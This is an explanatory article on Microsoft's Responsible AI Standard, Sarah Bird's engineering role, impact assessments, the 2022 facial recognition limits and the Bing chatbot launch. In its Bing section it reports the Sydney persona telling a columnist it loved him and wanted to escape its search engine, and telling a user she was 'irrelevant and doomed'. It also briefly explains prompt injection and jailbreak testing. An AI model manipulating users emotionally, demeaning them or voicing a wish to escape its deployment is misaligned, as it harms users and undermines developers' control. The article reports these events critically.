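# Sarah Bird on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and transparency reporting

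## Sarah Bird's role and the move from the 2019 Standard to the 2022 Standard

The Responsible AI Standard is Microsoft's internal rulebook for building AI systems. It turns six broad principles, including fairness and accountability, into tasks that product teams must complete before and after releasing a system. Microsoft launched version 1 internally in 2019, published version 2 in June 2022 and described a re-engineered version in 2026. Since May 2024, it has also published a yearly Transparency Report on its responsible AI programme.

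Sarah Bird, Microsoft's Chief Product Officer of Responsible AI, leads the engineering side of that programme. Her team works out how to test AI systems for particular risks and builds tools to reduce those risks. Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, leads the policy side, which drafts the rules. Bird therefore talks about the Standard mostly as someone who has to make it work in software.

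### Bird's career

Bird came to Microsoft in 2013 as a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley. She said on the podcast Syntax (2025) that she got into AI ethics while working on a "decision technology" based on reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries different options and learns from the results. For example, it might show a reader a sports article, then a cooking article, and learn which one the reader prefers. Potential customers asked whether they could use the technology to interview people automatically. Bird thought this might be possible but doubted that they should do it. She formed the research group FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) with Hanna Wallach and Kate Crawford, two researchers who sat near her.

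Kertscher's (2024) university alumni profile, *Meet the Woman in Charge of Responsible AI at Microsoft*, credits Bird with starting the group. Her official Microsoft biography, *Sarah Bird*, describes her as one of several founding researchers, which fits her own account better.

Bird spent a year and a half at Facebook between 2017 and 2019, working on AI fairness and helping found the company's AI ethics group, so she was away from Microsoft for much of the run-up to version 1 of the Standard. After she returned, she led the development of responsible AI tools for Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's cloud service for building models, according to an earlier O'Reilly biography, *Sarah Bird*. By August 2023, 85 people worked under her.

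In Masters of Scale's *How Microsoft is democratizing safe AI*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Bird explained her job using the example of prompt injection, an attack in which text fed to an AI system makes it ignore its developer's instructions. When such attacks first appeared, part of her team had to define the risk and build tests to find where it occurred. The next steps were to develop mitigations and to turn the tests and defences into production tools that Microsoft's developers and customers could run without an expert beside them. She said Microsoft ships thousands of AI features a year and her specialists cannot sit with every product team.

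### Who does what

The Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of Microsoft's board of directors oversees the company's responsible AI programme. Under it, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, co-lead the Responsible AI Council, which brings together business leaders and people from research, policy and engineering, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). The Council meets quarterly, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) still names Smith as a co-leader.

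Crampton's Office of Responsible AI, created in 2019, does the daily policy work. According to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, a documentation page for customers, the Office sets internal policy, defines who governs what, supplies resources to teams, reviews sensitive uses of AI and helps shape public policy. Aether, an advisory committee on AI ethics that Microsoft set up in 2017, contributes research and advice. Bird works on the engineering side and is also a member of Aether.

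Inside its product groups, Microsoft relies on Responsible AI Champions, employees who help colleagues apply the Standard. The Champions programme began in 2020 and had more than 140 members by the end of 2023. Microsoft has since added a chain of command. According to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), a corporate vice president in each group is accountable for compliance and sits on the Council, a division lead runs the process, and lead Champions keep teams informed.

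The same report explains how these bodies develop a new policy and gives the clearest account of where Bird's engineers fit. The Office of Responsible AI decides that a new policy is needed, based on changes in the law, reviews of products before launch and reports of incidents. It then leads the drafting, consulting researchers, engineers and lawyers. Meanwhile, the responsible AI engineering team builds the tools and writes the technical instructions that go with the policy. Product engineers see both before launch. In effect, this process provides an ongoing fix for the problem Bird found in version 1.

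### What was wrong with version 1

Microsoft formally adopted its six AI principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Version 1 of the Standard followed in the autumn of 2019. (Bird has placed it at "about 2018" from memory, but Microsoft's own documents agree on 2019.)

Bird called Version 1 "not very actionable" in an August 2023 interview for *Bird’s eye view* on CTech, the English-language site of the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. It amounted to an instruction to make the system fair, with little guidance on how, and product teams struggled to implement it. In her view, a team needs someone to decide what fairness means for a system and someone to spell out how to achieve it.

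This judgement comes from a contributor to the replacement, more than a year after it came out. Still, it matches Microsoft's (2022) announcement of version 2, which presented the new text as "much more actionable and concrete". An outside commentator similarly told VentureBeat that Microsoft had tied each principle to specific subgoals, and those subgoals to kinds of system, which gave practitioners a way past the vagueness they meet when applying principles.

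### How version 2 works

Version 2 has four layers. The top layer is a principle, such as accountability. Each principle has goals, which are outcomes that a team must try to secure. These goals supply the definition that Bird identified as missing. Each goal is divided into numbered requirements, which supply the missing "how" by listing the steps that the team must take. The bottom layer consists of tools and practices that Microsoft recommends for particular requirements but does not impose.

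The text that Microsoft (2022) released contains 17 goals, each with a line stating which systems it covers.

| Principle | Goal | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A1 Impact assessment | All |
| | A2 Oversight of significant adverse impacts | All |
| | A3 Fit for purpose | All |
| | A4 Data governance and management | All |
| | A5 Human oversight and control | All |
| Transparency | T1 System intelligibility for decision making | Systems meant to inform decisions by or about people |
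| | T2 Communication to stakeholders | All |
| | T3 Disclosure of AI interaction | Systems that impersonate human interaction, unless the use of AI is obvious; systems that make or alter images, audio or video that could pass as authentic |
| Fairness | F1 Quality of service | Systems that might serve demographic groups unequally, where Microsoft can remedy this by building them differently |
| | F2 Allocation of resources and opportunities | Systems that directly affect who gets jobs, housing, schooling, medical care, insurance, welfare support or financial services |
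| | F3 Minimization of stereotyping, demeaning, and erasing outputs | Systems whose outputs describe or depict people, cultures or society |
| Reliability and safety | RS1 Reliability and safety guidance | All |
| | RS2 Failures and remediations | All |
| | RS3 Ongoing monitoring, feedback, and evaluation | All |
| Privacy and security | PS1 Privacy Standard compliance | Wherever Microsoft's Privacy Standard applies |
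| | PS2 Security Policy compliance | Wherever Microsoft's Security Policy applies |
| Inclusiveness | I1 Accessibility Standards compliance | Wherever Microsoft's Accessibility Standards apply |

Nine goals apply to every AI system, and five apply depending on what the system does. The last three contain no requirements of their own and only point to older company policies. That probably explains why Microsoft's customer documentation refers to 14 goals instead of 17.

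The requirements are much more specific than their titles suggest. A5 requires a team to name the people who will oversee the system and to design it so that those people know when and how to interrupt it. The team must then test whether they can do so in realistic conditions, using a version close to release. RS2 requires the team to record how long it would take to roll back the whole system after an unforeseen failure. Every team must also fill in an impact assessment early in development and report any sensitive use to the Office of Responsible AI, and each of these two requirements leads into a separate procedure.

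Much of this depends on Responsible Release Criteria, Microsoft's term for the targets a system should meet before launch. Version 2 is much firmer about procedure than about the level of performance required. Each team sets its own numbers, and a missed target does not always stop a release. For human oversight, a team that falls short must agree with its reviewers on a plan for managing the gap until it can close it.

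### Three kinds of fairness

Bird's favourite example of the change is fairness, which version 2 splits into three goals. In the CTech interview, she said that the three kinds of fairness differ, and that her colleagues "have to test for them differently" and solve them differently.

*Quality of service* concerns whether a system works equally well for different people. Microsoft's own example is speech recognition. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black and African American speakers as for white ones. Microsoft concluded that its pre-release testing had not covered enough of the variety in how people speak. It hired a sociolinguist and set out to collect more speech data, and it says the Standard records the process it followed.

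Goal F1 follows that pattern. The team identifies groups at risk of worse service, including groups defined by a combination of factors, such as age and gender. It checks whether its data represent those groups and collects more where they do not. It then measures performance separately for each group (disaggregated evaluation) and compares the results with any minimum level it has set for all groups and with a maximum gap between them. The gap may be absolute or relative, and the choice can matter a lot. Error rates of 2% and 4% differ by only two percentage points, but one is double the other. If a gap remains, the team must reconsider the design, document any factor that justifies the difference and tell customers, but F1 does not forbid releasing the system with a disclosed gap.

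*Allocation* concerns who gets what. Bird's example is a model that decides whom to offer credit. The model might accurately predict from its data that one group should receive more than another, yet people might still find the result unfair because it reinforces an existing imbalance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model judges 90% of applicants correctly in each of two groups, but approves 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. Accuracy is the same for both groups, but their approval rates differ by 30 percentage points. Goal F2 has the team compare the rates at which each group receives the resource. The team again sets its own maximum difference and must work to reduce any gap, though it may document factors that justify what remains.

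*Representation* concerns how a system portrays people. Bird's example in 2023 was Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI search assistant, whose language might stereotype or demean a group, or overrepresent one group and underrepresent another. In 2025 she added the example of a system that leaves out a whole group when asked for a list. The other two tests would miss these problems because one compares error rates across groups, such as speakers of different dialects, and the other examines decisions such as who gets a loan. Under goal F3, the team therefore writes a plan for probing the system's outputs, and Microsoft recommends red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave.

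F3 is also the loosest of the three. Teams must set release criteria for F1 and F2 but not for F3, and Microsoft concedes in the text that methods for reducing F3's harms are less advanced than those for the other two. Yet Bird calls representation the type of fairness that matters for generative AI, which Microsoft built into its main products within a year of publishing version 2.

All three goals cover how a system behaves, not whether its use affects groups unequally in society at large. Bird made this distinction on the Masters of Scale podcast, where she gave the example of an AI system that could pass every test and still reinforce traditional power structures.

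### Who wrote version 2

A core working group of more than 30 people wrote version 2, according to a reference guide that Microsoft published alongside it. The guide lists their professions, including research scientists, lawyers, designers and engineers, but not their names. It also credits a 2020 report from a German group on putting AI ethics into practice as a partial source for the layering of principles, goals, requirements and tools. Many of the requirements began as items on a fairness checklist that Wallach and three colleagues designed with people who build AI systems. The checklist may be one reason why version 2 reads more like a work plan than its predecessor, as Bird described it.

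Bird's role is less clear. Microsoft says she "contributed to the creation of" the Standard, both in her company biography and in a profile for its Ignite conference. Neither source says which version she worked on or that she was in the working group. She wrote none of the works in the reference guide, six of which Wallach co-wrote. Her most concrete link to the text is Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing gaps between groups. Bird led its product development, and Microsoft recommends it in the Standard's bottom layer for both quality of service and allocation.

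## Impact assessments, sensitive-use reviews and the 2022 limits on facial recognition

A product team first applies the Standard to a system by completing an impact assessment, a form describing what the team plans to build, whom the system will affect and what could go wrong. The template that Microsoft (2022) released with version 2 of the Standard has five parts, and a companion guide from Microsoft (2022) works through them using an imaginary hospital system.

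Teams typically complete the form while they are still defining the product. Under Microsoft's Standard, reviewers must approve it before development starts, and each organisation within the company chooses its reviewers through its own compliance process. The team must update the form at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before it moves to a new release stage.

### How a team fills in the form

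The imaginary system, HEROS (Hospital Employee and Resource Optimization System), predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital so that staff can allocate beds and plan nurses' shifts. Its developers trained it on records from a single hospital.

In part one, the team names the system, its authors and its reviewers, gives the planned release dates and explains in plain language what it is building and why. It also lists the countries and languages the system will cover. It then defines each intended use by stating who will use the system, why and where. Microsoft advises teams to list every use they can think of, however outlandish, and then sort the list. The HEROS team comes up with five uses.

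| Possible use of HEROS | Category |
|---|---|
| Staff allocate beds to surgery patients | Intended |
| Administrators schedule shifts | Intended |
| Insurers deny benefits for stays longer than the prediction | Unsupported |
| Staff refuse treatment because of the system's predictions | Unsupported |
| Staff hack the system to change nurses' shifts | Misuse |

Part two is the longest, and the team repeats it for every intended use. It starts with fitness for purpose, or whether the system would solve the problem. The team must explain why AI would do better than other approaches and what evidence would show this. Microsoft accepts a wide range of evidence, from experiments to "marketing reports or trend analyses", so a team could complete this step with fairly weak support. The guide is stricter about what a system's outputs represent. In one of its examples, a system is unfit because it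 treats smiling as a measure of emotion, when smiling, unlike emotion, is not an internal state.

Next, the team lists stakeholders and the possible benefits and harms for each. Stakeholders include people who never use the system, such as patients' relatives. In the HEROS example, one team member suggests that patients are the end users, and a colleague points out that staff operate the system. The team also separates emergency patients from scheduled ones, because the model may predict less accurately for emergency patients, whose medical histories the hospital may lack. A scheduled patient might benefit by arranging childcare around the predicted stay, but might be harmed if staff misread a prediction and allocate the bed for too short a time.

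The fairness questions in the example bring up a possible harm to patients on low incomes, who may have gone home early in the past for financial reasons. A model trained on their records might predict short stays for similar patients, even very sick ones, and they might not get a bed as a result. The team treats this as an allocation problem because HEROS allocates a healthcare resource, and it plans to look for disparities in both the predictions and the allocation of beds. Checking the model's accuracy against past stays could easily miss the problem, because those stays may have been too short.

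Part two ends with multiple-choice questions about how mature the technology is, how hard the task is, how unpredictable the setting is and what role people play. The options for people's role range from only troubleshooting after an alert to giving approval before the system can proceed.

Part three covers limitations, failures, misuse and uses that need special handling. Microsoft suggests that teams think like a hacker or imagine a very negative news story about their system. Part four covers data. For instance, a system trained on British hospital records would need retraining before hospitals elsewhere could use it. In part five, the team lists all the harms it has found, matches each to a goal in the Standard where possible, and drafts a plan to reduce it. Reviewers then sign after confirming that people with different expertise contributed.

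### Restricted, unsupported and sensitive uses

Part three of an assessment can trigger further action. A *restricted use* is one that the Office of Responsible AI has placed specific limits on, usually on development or deployment. The Office periodically revises its list of these uses, so teams must check the list whenever they complete or review an assessment and follow any limits that apply. Neither the template nor the guide includes the list.

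An *unsupported use* is a foreseeable use that the team did not design or test the system for, or a use that Microsoft recommends customers avoid. An example would be using a handwriting reader to check whether a signature is genuine. The label is mainly a warning, and the Standard requires teams to describe such limits in their customer documentation.

A *sensitive use* may go ahead, but the team must report it to the Office and follow any extra requirements that result. The template contains three triggers, and meeting any one of them is enough:

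1. **"Consequential impact on legal position or life opportunities."** The use or misuse of the system could affect a person's legal status or legal rights. It also counts if it could affect access to credit, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare, or the terms on which a person gets them.
2. **"Risk of physical or psychological injury."** The use or misuse could result in significant injury of either kind to an individual.
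3. **"Threat to human rights."** The use or misuse could "restrict, infringe upon, or undermine the ability to realize" an individual's human rights.

These triggers are broad because they cover misuse as well as use and require only that a harm *could* happen. The HEROS team concludes that all five uses on its list are sensitive, including routine shift scheduling. A use can also be both unsupported and sensitive, such as an insurer's denial of benefits.

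An Aether working group proposed the criteria in 2017, before the Standard existed, according to *Aether Committee*, a page on Eric Horvitz's website. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who co-founded Aether with Brad Smith, gives a longer version that names particular rights, such as privacy, freedom of movement and peaceful assembly. His version also sets a higher bar by requiring "a significant probability" of harm. Microsoft still defined the three categories of use in much the same way in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which it filed with the OECD.

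### From report to binding requirements

Microsoft's May 2023 policy paper *Governing AI* contains the fullest account of a sensitive-use review. The Sensitive Uses team in the Office of Responsible AI sorts incoming cases and begins a review with the project team and its Responsible AI Champion. The reviewers read the impact assessment and product documentation, talk to the project team throughout, and consult specialists elsewhere in the company.

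If a case is new or its potential impact is particularly high, the reviewers take it to the Sensitive Uses Panel, a group of Microsoft experts in fields such as engineering, human rights and law. After the Panel advises, the Sensitive Uses team issues requirements that the project must meet to go forward, in addition to the Standard's ordinary requirements.

Copilot for Security, an AI assistant for people who investigate cyberattacks, went through this process. Microsoft said in 2024 that the product team realised while filling in its impact assessment that the tool might qualify as a sensitive use, and reported it early in development. Security analysts sometimes need to see offensive text or malicious code that a consumer product would block, so the team let them decide when to view it. The team also had to monitor the product during its phased release, and dealt with responsible AI problems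 weekly.

A review can also split a request. In a training module, *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, Microsoft describes a law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition for three purposes: identifying drivers at traffic stops, checking people into prisons and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The reviewers refused the first as premature, because the technology was not mature enough to limit the harm when it made mistakes. They allowed a trial inside the prisons, on condition that people kept control of the system, the customer trained its staff and the customer came back to Microsoft before going any further. (This was under an older procedure, in which a working group of Aether heard the difficult cases and senior executives had the last word on new, high-impact ones.)

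Microsoft's own documents largely support the objection that the company is reviewing itself. The project team writes the assessment, its own part of the company chooses the reviewers, and the Panel consists of Microsoft employees. *Governing AI* describes no outside reviewer and no way for people affected by a system to appeal. The Office is at least separate from the teams that want to ship products, and its reviews can cost the company money. After one review, Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body and dashboard cameras. But the public knows about that refusal because Smith chose to talk about it, so it is hard to judge how often reviewers say no.

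### Bird's announcement on facial recognition

Microsoft had an early chance to apply the new Standard to facial recognition, a product it was already selling. On 21 June 2022, the day the company published version 2 of the Standard, Bird announced two changes in a blog post. She was then principal group product manager at Azure AI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft stops selling emotion-reading tech, limits face recognition* (2022).

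The first change was Limited Access, a policy that came out of the sensitive-use reviews. Microsoft had already used similar controls for Custom Neural Voice, a service that makes a synthetic copy of a person's voice. Under Limited Access, a customer must apply, disclose the intended use and agree to the terms of service. The use must be one that Microsoft has already defined as acceptable.

In her post for Microsoft, Bird said that new customers would have to apply to use facial recognition in three Azure services, effective immediately. Existing customers had a year to apply and would lose access after 30 June 2023 unless Microsoft had approved their use. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022), the policy applied to features that establish who someone is, whether by verifying a claimed identity, searching for a particular person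 or recognising a celebrity. Software that only detects a face in an image, or detects blur or glasses, stayed open to everyone.

Microsoft's second change was to retire tools that infer emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers could no longer get access, effective immediately, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using the tools. Hill (2022) reported in the New York Times article *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* that the emotion tool had sorted expressions into eight categories, including anger, contempt and surprise.

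Bird gave four reasons. Three concerned emotion in particular:

- Reading emotions from faces raises questions about privacy.
- Researchers do not agree on a definition of "emotions".
- The link between expression and feeling does not generalise across uses, regions and demographic groups.

Her fourth reason applied to all the sensitive attributes. If any developer can call an API that predicts them, someone can use the predictions to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

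The second and third reasons are about fitness for purpose. If a scowl does not reliably mean anger, training a system to detect scowls more accurately will not make it reliable at detecting anger. Age has a clear definition and a system can estimate it with some success, so the case for withdrawing the age tool rests mostly on misuse. In her interview with Hill, Crampton also objected that the gender tool recognised only two genders, which she called inconsistent with Microsoft's values.

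Bird also wrote about fairness in the facial recognition features that Microsoft kept. She said some errors that had looked like demographic bias came from dark or blurry photographs, but acknowledged that poor images can be concentrated in particular groups. Microsoft released a tool that flags bad lighting, blur or an awkward head angle before the system tries to match a face. The company also pointed customers to Fairlearn to run tests on their own data.

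### How outsiders judged the limits

Gizmodo Australia called the retirement of the emotion tools "a major win for privacy advocates". Microsoft went further than Google by removing emotion recognition from its face service entirely. Reuters reported that Google's cloud business had blocked 13 planned emotions from its own tool the year before and put four existing ones under review.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubted that Microsoft had given up much. He suggested in a New York Times story reprinted by Jordan News (2022) that some of these systems were not very valuable commercially. He expected companies to keep other invasive technologies, such as targeted advertising, because they were a "cash cow". His suggestion is hard to test because Microsoft could not tell the Times how many people used the features it was dropping.

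Andrew McStay, who studies emotion-reading technology, made the most detailed criticism in the Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*. He welcomed the Standard's practical guidance but wondered whether the retirement was "an easy win", since the product did not work and was hurting the company's reputation. He also noted that the commitment covered only open-ended access through Azure Face, while Microsoft had a 2020 patent for scoring meetings partly on participants' expressions and had worked on software to show a speaker the most expressive members of an online audience. McStay wanted the whole company to stop processing data about emotions, with a possible exception for avatars that mirror a face without labelling or recording anything.

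Crampton's announcement for Microsoft supports his reading. The company decided to "carefully analyze" every system that claims to infer emotions, whether from faces or anything else, which commits it to reviewing each case but leaves it free to approve such systems.

The exception for face detection in Bird's post matters little, since finding a face does not identify anyone. The accessibility exception is harder to reconcile with her reasons. Microsoft said it would keep using the retired capabilities in controlled products such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to people with visual impairments. This deals with misuse, because Microsoft decides what the app does and outside developers cannot build on the predictions. But if a face is a poor guide to emotion, it is just as poor a guide for a blind user. The exception makes more sense for attributes such as hair colour,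 where the validity of the predictions is less in doubt.

Reuters also noted that Microsoft urged customers to avoid uses that infringe on privacy or strain the technology, such as identifying minors, but did not explicitly ban them. The application process partly makes up for this, because Microsoft can reject uses that are not on its approved list, but it also makes the strength of the policy depend on decisions that outsiders cannot see. Forrester analyst Merritt Maxim said in TechTarget's *Microsoft reins in AI facial and voice recognition tech* that the company was taking "a time out" and that the potential for abuse and bias remained.

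Microsoft had separately stopped selling facial recognition to police in the United States in 2020, saying that the law needed to be clearer. Washington and Massachusetts had since passed rules on police use. Crampton told Hill that the company had considered selling to police in states with such laws and had decided against it for now, but that this could change as the law did.

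## Generative AI products and the first Transparency Report, 2023 to 2024

In February 2023, eight months after Bird announced the limits on facial recognition, Microsoft launched a new version of its search engine Bing with a chatbot. The chatbot summarised search results, held conversations and wrote poems and letters. In April, Microsoft (2023) explained that it ran partly on GPT-4, a large language model from Microsoft's partner OpenAI.

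### Bird's account of the Bing launch

Bird told CTech in August 2023 that Microsoft could release GPT-4 products quickly because it had spent years on responsible AI groundwork that each new product could reuse. GPT-4 also sped up testing. Bird's colleagues built a prompt from a 20-page Microsoft guideline that expert linguists used to classify hate speech, and GPT-4 could then score conversations without a person reading them. She said its labels were almost as good as a human's, but gave no figures.

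An automatic grader can review far more conversations than a group of linguists can, so it is good for measuring how often a chatbot produces hate speech. But it checks only for what the guideline describes, and a GPT-4 grader may miss some of the same things a GPT-4 chatbot gets wrong. Bird said that no single technology could be the solution.

Sydney is an example of a problem such a grader would miss. It was Microsoft's old code name for the chatbot, which began using it as the name of a persona in conversations of 15 or more questions. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him, that he was not happily married and that it wanted to escape its search engine. None of this is hate speech, and a test of short exchanges would have ended before the persona appeared.

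When CTech asked about Sydney, Bird said her colleagues were working with researchers and linguists on when a chatbot may behave "in a humanlike way" and when it crosses a line. So six months after the launch, Microsoft was still working out which humanlike behaviour should count as a failure in testing.

Days before the launch, Brad Smith wrote in Microsoft's *Meeting the AI moment* (2023) that the company's experts had studied the technology's potential harms and built "bespoke measurement pipelines". Bird agreed that the preparation had been long, but said the system "was not fully tested until it reached the users". After the launch, her colleagues went through users' examples every day, looked for patterns and adjusted the system, such as by rewriting its standing instructions. She was happy with the outcome because they could fix problems quickly. She also accepted that Bing still made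 mistakes. In April it had repeated a false accusation of sexual harassment against the law professor Jonathan Turley, citing the column in which he complained that ChatGPT had made the same accusation.

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended this approach more bluntly, saying "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as an example of companies testing "in the wild" and argues that they should keep products in the lab until they are safe. Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who had doubted the value of the facial recognition limits, also thought Microsoft should have waited. In an NPR story carried by WFAE (2023), he called the launch "not a responsible way to release a product". Microsoft was already bringing the chatbot to smartphones by 22 February,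 according to Associated Press' *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes* (2023).

I think Bird is right that some failures appear only in use. But that is a reason to start with a small group of users and listen carefully to them, and Microsoft had a chance to do so in India.

### The tests in India

Months before the launch, the chatbot told a user in India that she was "irrelevant and doomed". She posted the reply on a Microsoft forum, where another user wrote that the bot needed to be removed or completely fixed. Semafor reported that the forum's customer service representative did not seem to know what they were talking about.

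Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, said after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Such feedback, which Goal RS3 of the Standard covers, had been posted on Microsoft's own website. A spokesperson told Semafor that the company had been testing chat features in India since late 2020, using earlier models, and that the lessons had helped with the new Bing.

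A more serious dispute concerns whether Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without approval. Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviews highly capable models. Microsoft wrote in October 2023 that the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. It said they had set up the process in 2021 and used it for GPT-4.

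Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, challenged this in a June 2024 New York Times story that the NZ Herald reprinted. He said Microsoft had begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board found out through reports that Bing was acting strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft's spokesperson Frank Shaw replied that the India tests had used no OpenAI models. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board approved it.

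Later reporting supports Kokotajlo's main claim. Windows Central relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported the same after more than 100 interviews, and added that OpenAI had advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says Microsoft first denied and then confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India.

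On this evidence, people in India were using GPT-4 before it had gone through the review that Microsoft later cited as an example of its caution. The forum complaints alone do not prove this, because an earlier model could have written those replies.

OpenAI also warned Microsoft to go slowly with GPT-4 in Bing because reducing its inaccurate and strange replies might take time, according to another Wall Street Journal report. The Tribune summarised that report in June 2023 in *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*.

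### The end of the ethics and society team

While preparing these products, Microsoft was breaking up a team that helped designers anticipate harm. The ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. On 6 March 2023, a month after the Bing launch, Microsoft told them it was eliminating the team, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The company was cutting 10,000 jobs at the time.

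A former member of the ethics team said product teams would read the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and not know how they applied, which is very close to Bird's complaint about version 1 of the Standard. The ethics team showed them how to apply the principles and wrote rules where none existed.

Platformer obtained audio of a meeting held after the first cut. In it, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, described "very very high" pressure from Kevin Scott, co-leader of the Responsible AI Council, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to get OpenAI's models to customers fast. When an employee asked him to reconsider, Montgomery declined and said the team was "evolving", with more of its work moving into product teams.

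Microsoft told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for its principles. Bird had 85 people working under her that August, which suggests the company was still investing. But total headcount is weak evidence of whether anyone took over this team's work.

In one of its last projects, the team wrote a memo in 2022 about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text using OpenAI's DALL-E. The team had found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The memo proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would sell an artist's work when someone searched for the name. Employees said Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several test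 countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if the company made other changes, but it did not tell Platformer what it had changed.

### Map, measure, manage

In 2023 Microsoft used the Standard to write requirements for generative AI that follow the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute. Product teams must map, measure and manage risks before launch, and repeat the process as the product changes. Microsoft set out the requirements in its first Transparency Report, in May 2024, and illustrated them with Copilot Studio, a tool that lets customers build chatbots without programming.

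*Mapping* means finding out what could go wrong. The team starts with the impact assessment and adds privacy reviews, security reviews and red teaming. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which dates from 2018, may attack the underlying model alone or the finished application with its safeguards in place. Testing the finished application matters because a safeguard can fail even when the model's weaknesses are well known. For Copilot Studio, one of the main risks was ungrounded answers, which contain information that is not in the customer's source documents.

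*Measuring* means finding out how often each problem occurs. A red teamer can show that a chatbot can give an ungrounded answer, but only a systematic test shows whether this happens once in ten questions or once in a thousand. Microsoft also measures the likelihood of hateful, violent, sexual or self-harm content, and the share of jailbreaks (attempts to get around the safety rules) that succeed.

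*Managing* means reducing the risks and then measuring them again. Some safeguards, such as filters that block harmful prompts and outputs, are part of the shared platform. Others, such as standing instructions or a notice that AI wrote the text, are part of the application. Microsoft also prefers to release products to a small group first.

After the Copilot Studio team adjusted the instructions, the pass rate for on-topic questions rose from 88.6% to 95.7%, which cut failures by about 62%. The chatbots also answered 6% more often, so the improvement did not come from refusing more questions. Citation accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but many citations were still wrong.

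GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, is a less convincing example of safety. The team identified the risk that the tool would write code that looked valid but was wrong, yet the results Microsoft published are mostly about whether programmers liked the tool. In a study of 450 developers at Accenture, 90% reported writing better code. In another study, of 36 participants, 85% felt more confident in their code's quality. Microsoft says the team also tested for insecure code, but the case study includes no results from those tests.

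### The central pre-release review

Once a team has done this work, senior experts review its tests and safeguards. They can recommend or require changes before launch. If they find gaps, they work with the product team and its leaders until they agree on further safeguards. In its description of the review, Microsoft does not say who decides if they cannot agree.

*7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly*, a Microsoft article based on interviews with Bird and Crampton, followed the first Transparency Report. In it, Bird argued for centralising this work. She said the technology was changing so fast that Microsoft had to focus on "getting it right once" and then reuse the lessons as much as possible. The company was building one set of responsible AI tools in Azure for all its teams. A central group could also see problems across many products and warn other teams. Microsoft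 was thus applying across the company the approach that Bird had used to explain the speed of the Bing launch.

The approach seems sensible for a company that ships so many AI features. Its main risk is that a mistake in a shared filter or test can affect every product that relies on it. User feedback partly addresses this risk. Bird also said in the article that Microsoft had to be "really humble" about not knowing how people would use the technology, and so needed to hear from them. Customer feedback, for example, had led Microsoft to offer creative, balanced and precise conversation styles in Bing.

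In the same article, Crampton objected to treating responsible AI as a checklist that a team adds just before shipping. The central review comes late, so it can only work well if the earlier mapping and measuring were done seriously.

Microsoft conducted the review and most of the red teaming without outsiders. Microsoft (2023) had promised in July 2023 that experts independent of the product team would red-team every high-risk system before deployment, and that it would share summaries with key stakeholders. Those experts could still be Microsoft employees. In May 2024 the company said it was building the capacity for outside testing of highly capable models, including on biosecurity and cybersecurity.

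### What the first Transparency Report counted

Smith and Crampton signed the report's foreword. They wrote that the report stemmed from a July 2023 pledge to publish an annual account of the responsible AI programme. They said this pledge went beyond the voluntary commitments that Microsoft and other AI companies had made to the White House.

Most of the headline figures count things that Microsoft did. They say much less about whether its products became safer.

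| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Over 900 sensitive-use submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023 | Activity: cases that employees reported |
| Nearly 70% of the 2023 cases related to generative AI | Activity: the mix of cases |
| Over 400 people working on responsible AI, more than half of them full-time | Resources |
| 30 responsible AI tools with over 100 features | Activity: tools that Microsoft released to customers |
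| 33 Transparency Notes since 2019 | Activity: documents explaining a service's uses and limits |
| 99% of employees completed a responsible AI module in 2023 | Activity: attendance, with no measure of what people learned |

If reviewers received about 600 sensitive-use cases in the four years before 2023, they averaged roughly 150 a year, so the 2023 caseload was about double that. About 210 of the 2023 cases involved generative AI. The figures cannot show whether products had become riskier or employees had become better at reporting them.

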